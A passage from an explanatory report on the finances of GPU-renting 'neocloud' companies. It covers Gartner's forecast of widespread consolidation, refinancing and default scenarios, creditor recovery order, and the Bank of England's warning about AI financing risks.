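SpaceX's deal also made the shortage slightly worse. The $43.6 billion it is borrowing is enough for ten loans the size of CoreWeave's. Some of the insurers and funds lending the money will then be able to take on less debt from other AI borrowers, and they are most likely to drop neoclouds without a customer like Meta.

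## Will hundreds of neoclouds fail, and who would bear the losses?

Musk's phrase "death and consolidation" covers both closures and takeovers, but lenders can lose most of their money in a closure and nothing in a takeover.

### How many neoclouds are there?

Musk didn't say where he got his figure of more than 200. The closest published match is SemiAnalysis' *ClusterMAX™ 2.0* (2025), which rated 84 companies that rent out GPUs. SemiAnalysis was tracking 209 such companies in November 2025, up from 124 about a year earlier. If the number kept growing at the same percentage rate, there would be roughly 350 by late 2026.

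A looser definition of "neocloud" gives a much higher count. The directory behind *State of GPU Cloud 2026 Q3* (2026) lists 588 operators, including hyperscalers, resellers and ordinary hosting companies. Only 101 offer Nvidia's B300, while 158 offer the RTX 4090, a graphics card made for gamers. Many of the listed companies have probably never borrowed to fill a data center with chips.

Nobody seems to have published a count of neoclouds with significant debt. Burch and Margulies (2026), in *Why 20% of Neoclouds Won't Survive The AI Boom*, describe a few leaders, such as CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN, that absorb most of the capital, many tiny newcomers and hardly anyone in between. The newcomers include the shoe company Allbirds and a whiskey importer. (Margulies runs a computing company himself.)

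Tiny neoclouds matter little to lenders, according to a rough calculation. If 200 of them each ran two megawatts, their equipment would cost about $11 billion, and lenders who financed 70 percent of it would have lent $7.8 billion. If all 200 failed and the lenders recovered nothing, they would lose less than the $9.5 billion that CoreWeave's creditors would lose if that company repaid only 80 percent of its $47.5 billion debt.

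### What did Gartner forecast?

In the best-known forecast, published on October 14, Gartner (2026) predicted that cost pressure and the lack of a distinctive business model would "force over 80% of neocloud providers to cease independent operations" by 2030, as quoted in Gibson (2026), *$3,5trn of AI infrastructure spend risks being exposed to impairment*.

News accounts differ on what this means. Osmonbekov wrote that 80 percent would stop operating, while Dina (2026), in *AI infrastructure spending*, correctly wrote that they would stop operating independently. If Microsoft bought a neocloud, the company would cease independent operations, but its GPUs would keep running and its lenders might get all their money back. *Musk and Gartner Warn of Heavy Realities for Neoclouds* (Business Matters, 2026) quotes Gartner as saying that the phrase could cover acquisitions, partnerships and outright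 failures. That reading is sensible, but the quotation isn't in the release.

Losing 80 percent of 209 companies would leave about 40. For that to happen by the end of 2030, about a third of the remaining neoclouds would have to disappear each year, with no new ones replacing them. SemiAnalysis's count had been growing by about two-thirds a year.

Gartner's main argument is the $4.9 trillion revenue gap mentioned earlier. Data center owners need $8.5 trillion in revenue through 2030 to cover announced capital spending, financing costs and the 12 percent return on invested capital that Gartner assumes investors require. (Osmonbekov puts the revenue needed at $8.6 trillion.) Gartner expects them to earn no more than $3.6 trillion.

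Dropping the 12 percent return wouldn't close the gap. *The AI boom is nearly $5 trillion short of paying for itself* (Hong, 2026) puts capital spending alone at $7.5 trillion from 2025 through 2030.

The forecast is more sensitive to the share of the AI industry's revenue that reaches data center owners. Hong reports that Gartner expects revenue from AI software, services and consumer products to reach $4.4 trillion by 2030, with no more than 30 percent going toward infrastructure. These figures are consistent if the $4.4 trillion is for 2030 alone and revenue over the whole period is about $12 trillion, since 30 percent of that is $3.6 trillion. At a 50 percent share, data center owners would earn $6 trillion, and closing the gap would require a share of about 70 percent.

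Gartner also assumes that AI companies keep spending at their current pace. In that case, it thinks owners might have to write down more than $3.5 trillion of infrastructure by the end of 2030. If revenue disappointed, though, companies would probably cut spending well before then. That would reduce the write-downs but hurt neoclouds, because their biggest customers would order less.

Gartner doesn't explain in the release how it got from a revenue gap to its 80 percent figure. It forecasts that spending on rented AI computing will grow from $66 billion in 2027 to $174 billion in 2030, too slowly for most providers to recover their investment before new chips replace the current ones. In June, Gartner (2026) had forecast that neoclouds would take 20 percent of a $267 billion AI cloud market by 2030, or about $53 billion.

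Those forecasts look low. CoreWeave expected fourth-quarter revenue equivalent to $19 billion a year, and SpaceX's contracts with Anthropic and Google are worth another $26 billion a year. Together, the two companies would already earn about 85 percent of what Gartner expected all neoclouds to earn in 2030. Either Gartner leaves out many of the large contracts with AI developers, or the market has grown faster than it forecast. Synergy forecasts nearly $400 billion for 2031, more than seven times Gartner's figure for 2030.

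Gartner's point about business models is stronger. Burch and Margulies report that customers now mostly rent "bare metal", meaning servers without extra software, which makes it easy to switch to a cheaper provider. New neoclouds would struggle in a price war because they pay 11 percent or more on their debt, compared with about 9 percent for established ones. Even so, the headline of Burch and Margulies's article puts the share that won't survive at 20 percent, a quarter of Gartner's figure, and like Gartner, they don't show how they derived it.

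### What happens when a neocloud can't refinance?

Feeley argues that neoclouds will fail when a loan falls due and nobody will refinance it, rather than from a lack of demand. The following example shows how this could happen to a company whose existing projects are all doing well.

Suppose a neocloud's parent company owns four projects like the one in the earlier example, each with $100 million of GPUs and a $70 million loan. The parent funded the rest with $120 million of notes at 10 percent interest. After loan payments, each project sends it $0.82 million a month, for a total of about $3.3 million. Each month the parent spends $1 million on staff and repairs and $1 million on interest, which leaves $1.3 million. It has promised a customer a fifth project but can't borrow the $30 million it must contribute.

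**Spending stops.** The neocloud can't complete its GPU order, and its GPU lender won't advance money for machines that haven't arrived. Suppliers ask for a deposit of 10 to 20 percent on new B300 servers, according to Burch and Margulies, so the company may lose a deposit of $10 million to $20 million. It also still owes about $0.5 million a month in rent on the empty hall.

**If delivery slips** far enough, the customer can cancel and ask for any prepayment back. Refunding a $10 million prepayment would use up the parent's remaining surplus for a year. Other customers may hear of the delay and refuse to pay in advance.

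**Lenders trap the cash.** If the late project falls under the same customer agreement as two of the running ones, the delay could trigger the cash traps in those two loans. The parent would then receive only $1.6 million a month, while staff, interest and the empty hall cost $2.5 million, leaving a monthly shortfall of about $0.9 million even though the customers of all four running projects were paying in full. Once its savings ran out, the parent would miss an interest payment on its notes, and cross-default terms could put its GPU loans in default too.

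**Lenders decide what to do.** They can change the terms of the loan, look for a buyer or seize the special-purpose borrower.

Changing the loan's terms is often the cheapest choice. After two years, each project still owes $43 million on its $70 million loan and has 30 months left to repay it. If the lender extends that to 48 months, the monthly payment falls from $1.65 million to $1.11 million. The project could then keep paying until rents fell by about 41 percent, rather than 25 percent. The lender takes the risk that the GPUs won't last until the loan ends, when they would be six years old.

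Lenders that take over a borrower need someone to run it. *Nobody knows what a used GPU cluster is worth* (McNulty, 2026) describes a $5 billion debt deal from June 2025 that lets lenders to Musk's AI company xAI take over its Colossus cluster near Memphis after a default. They could rent it to other AI companies until they had recovered their money. But McNulty cites a failure rate of roughly 9 percent a year for data center GPUs, which means about 50 failures a day in a cluster of 200,000. A lender without experienced engineers could quickly lose the rental income, so it would probably hire another neocloud to run the cluster or sell the cluster to one.

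Feeley expects the consolidation to be fast because so much depends on refinancing dates, but those dates are far apart. Nebius has to repay Citi by October 2027, while CoreWeave's first senior notes aren't due until June 2030. Unless demand falls generally, large neoclouds would more likely get into trouble one at a time, and the others could buy their projects.

### Who gets paid, and in what order?

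The parent's creditors can collect only from the parent's own assets and whatever a project has left after paying its running costs and GPU lenders. A bridge lender like Citi, which has a claim on most of the parent's property, is paid first. Noteholders, customers owed refunds and landlords with unpaid rent have no security, so they usually share what remains in proportion to their claims, before shareholders get anything.

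The table shows a failed neocloud with a $700 million GPU loan that the parent company guarantees. The parent has $80 million of other assets. The lenders first sell the GPUs and contracts, then claim any shortfall from the parent.

| | Owed or invested | Recovered if the GPUs and contracts sell for $800 million | Recovered if they sell for $600 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU lenders | $700 million | $700 million | $620 million |
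| Noteholders | $200 million | $120 million | $40 million |
| Landlords | $50 million | $30 million | $10 million |
| Customers owed refunds | $50 million | $30 million | $10 million |
| Shareholders | $100 million | Nothing | Nothing |

When the sale price falls by a quarter, the GPU lenders lose 11 percent of their money and the noteholders' recovery drops from 60 to 20 cents on the dollar. The noteholders recover less because the project has no surplus to pass to the parent, and because the guarantee lets the GPU lenders compete with them for the parent's $80 million. Without the guarantee, noteholders would get about 27 cents at the lower price.

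Customers who haven't prepaid lose much less money, but they may lose their computing capacity. Experts interviewed for *What happens if your neocloud fails?* (Kulp, 2026) mostly expected a restructuring or a sale, after which the data centers would keep running under a new owner, possibly at new prices. Greg Clark of the technology company GDT warned that a customer forced to move would find it very hard to get replacement capacity. Holger Mueller, an analyst at Constellation Research, thought moving would be only a nuisance for a company training models if it could find capacity, but much harder for one whose daily operations ran on the neocloud.

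### Who stands behind the lenders?

GPU lenders include banks, insurers and private credit funds, which also lend to one another. Feeley cites US regulators' estimate that banks had promised about $445 billion of loans to private credit funds by mid-2025. The figure covers private credit funds of every kind, and AI is only part of what they finance.

Banks have some protection when they lend to a fund instead of directly to a neocloud, because the fund's investors, often pension funds and insurers, bear losses first. Suppose a fund raises $60 from investors, borrows $40 from a bank and lends all $100 to neoclouds. The bank loses money only if the fund loses more than $60.

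But banks have other links to AI. 李 reports that JPMorgan's finance chief, Jeremy Barnum, said the bank's exposure had spread to construction loans, stock markets and companies' working capital.

A downgrade can put pressure on insurers before anyone defaults. Under US capital rules cited by Feeley, a life insurer must set aside about $1 million against a $100 million bond rated A-, and $9.5 million if the rating falls to single B. A downgrade of a large GPU loan could lead insurers to sell it, or at least stop buying similar ones, while the customer was still paying. The loan behind CoreWeave's Meta contract from March is rated close to the top of that range, so a downgrade could hurt its owners even if the loan was eventually repaid in full.

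### Are powered sites worth more than chips?

Feeley thinks lenders have focused too much on GPUs, because the scarce asset is a site that already has power. If neoclouds restructure, he expects buyers to pay for the electricity connection and treat the chips as inventory.

The delivery times support him. Burch and Margulies wrote in June that a buyer could get new B300 servers in 8 to 16 weeks, while North American utilities were quoting four to seven years for a grid connection. Feeley's own figure, a median of 61 months, measures how long new power plants, not data centers, took to connect.

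However, neoclouds like CoreWeave lease most of their sites, so the landlord and the landlord's lenders would benefit most from a scarce building. A neocloud's creditors benefit if its rent is low, because a bankrupt company can usually transfer a lease to a new tenant, who might pay for it. The lenders on CoreWeave's DDTL 5.0 have a claim on the leases as well as the GPUs, which is one way to address Feeley's concern.

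An asset can stay useful and still ruin the people who paid for it. Feeley gives the example of Global Crossing, which said it had spent more than $15 billion on a fiber-optic network. Bankruptcy cut its roughly $11 billion of debt and preferred stock to $200 million, and in December 2003 a Singaporean state-linked company bought 61.5 percent of the business for $250 million. That price and the remaining debt valued the whole company at about $600 million, or 4 percent of what the network had cost, though the cables carried traffic for years afterward.

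The fiber comparison is probably too gloomy for GPU lenders in 2026. Fiber companies had built far more capacity than anyone was using, whereas neoclouds were turning customers away. The comparison would fit better if the chip surplus Feeley expects in 2027 appeared.

### Has any neocloud failed yet?

No bankruptcy or insolvency of a neocloud seems to have made the news by early December 2026. Closures and takeovers of small private companies are harder to track, however, and lenders can change the terms of a loan without disclosing it. Some neoclouds on SemiAnalysis's list may therefore have gone out of business unreported, though the failure of a company as large as Nebius or CoreWeave would have made the news.

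Some projects ran into trouble. Wheatley (2026) reported on October 19, in *Neocloud operator Nscale's IPO plans could be at risk*, that Microsoft had cancelled a data center project with Nscale in Britain. 李 reports that Blue Owl had failed to attract outside investors to a $4 billion CoreWeave data center project. Neither setback caused the neocloud involved to fail.

Nscale had another large customer in Anthropic, which in 2026 committed about $45 billion to Nscale and $35 billion to Lambda, another neocloud, according to *Despite record AI growth, neoclouds' finances are under pressure* (Gibson, 2026). Gibson adds that neoclouds were spending far more cash than they brought in, so even with such commitments they needed lenders to get data centers built and running.

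### The case against mass failure

High demand is the best reason to expect takeovers instead of closures. Brokers told Burch and Margulies that customers wanted 50 times as much computing capacity as was available. That is anecdotal, and brokers have reason to exaggerate, but the behavior of GPU owners also suggests high demand. They were holding on to so many of their old chips that it was easier to buy a new B300 than a used H100.

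A failing neocloud with running GPUs would therefore attract buyers. Its customers would also want it to survive because they couldn't easily move, and some might pay in advance to keep it open. Its lenders would have good reason to keep the GPUs running, because they could earn more by renting them out than by selling them quickly.

This doesn't help a company whose only asset is an unfinished site, and it depends on the shortage lasting. Burch and Margulies estimate that newcomers have three to five years before they lose their customers to large new data centers. That would be between 2029 and 2031, about when Gartner expects most neoclouds to have lost their independence. Small neoclouds would lose customers first, since few of their customers sign for longer than 12 months.

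Gartner's 80 percent is therefore believable if most of the companies are small and many sell themselves to larger ones. Lenders would lose large sums only if several big neoclouds failed while GPU rents were falling, and nothing like that had happened by early December.

### The Bank of England's warning

A fall in demand large enough to do that would also hurt many companies besides neoclouds. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" in the *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on November 26. The committee warned that the growing links between lenders and borrowers made stress in one area more likely to spread to another.

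The Bank of England expected hyperscalers to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as the year before and about 8 percent of all investment-grade corporate bond sales, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). It put hyperscalers' total potential exposure at just over $4 trillion. This figure covers Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX. Faisal (2026), in *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress*, explains that it counts existing debt, leases, guarantees and promises to buy equipment. It is not an estimate of losses.

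CoreWeave's debt equals about 1 percent of that $4 trillion, so even its complete failure would be small by comparison. It could still spread losses, because its landlords would have trouble refinancing their buildings, insurers might stop buying similar loans, and other neoclouds would have to pay more to borrow.

Losses could also spread in the opposite direction, which would be more dangerous. A cut in AI spending by Meta or Microsoft would hurt many neoclouds, landlords and their lenders at the same time.

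The Committee said that spillovers between markets had been limited so far and that the UK financial system had been resilient. It was more worried about several problems occurring at once. Government bond yields were near two-decade highs in several advanced economies, hedge funds had borrowed heavily to trade government bonds, and the AI boom's demand for capital may have been pushing up interest rates. In those conditions, investors who lost money on AI debt might have to sell government bonds or other assets to raise cash while others were also selling.
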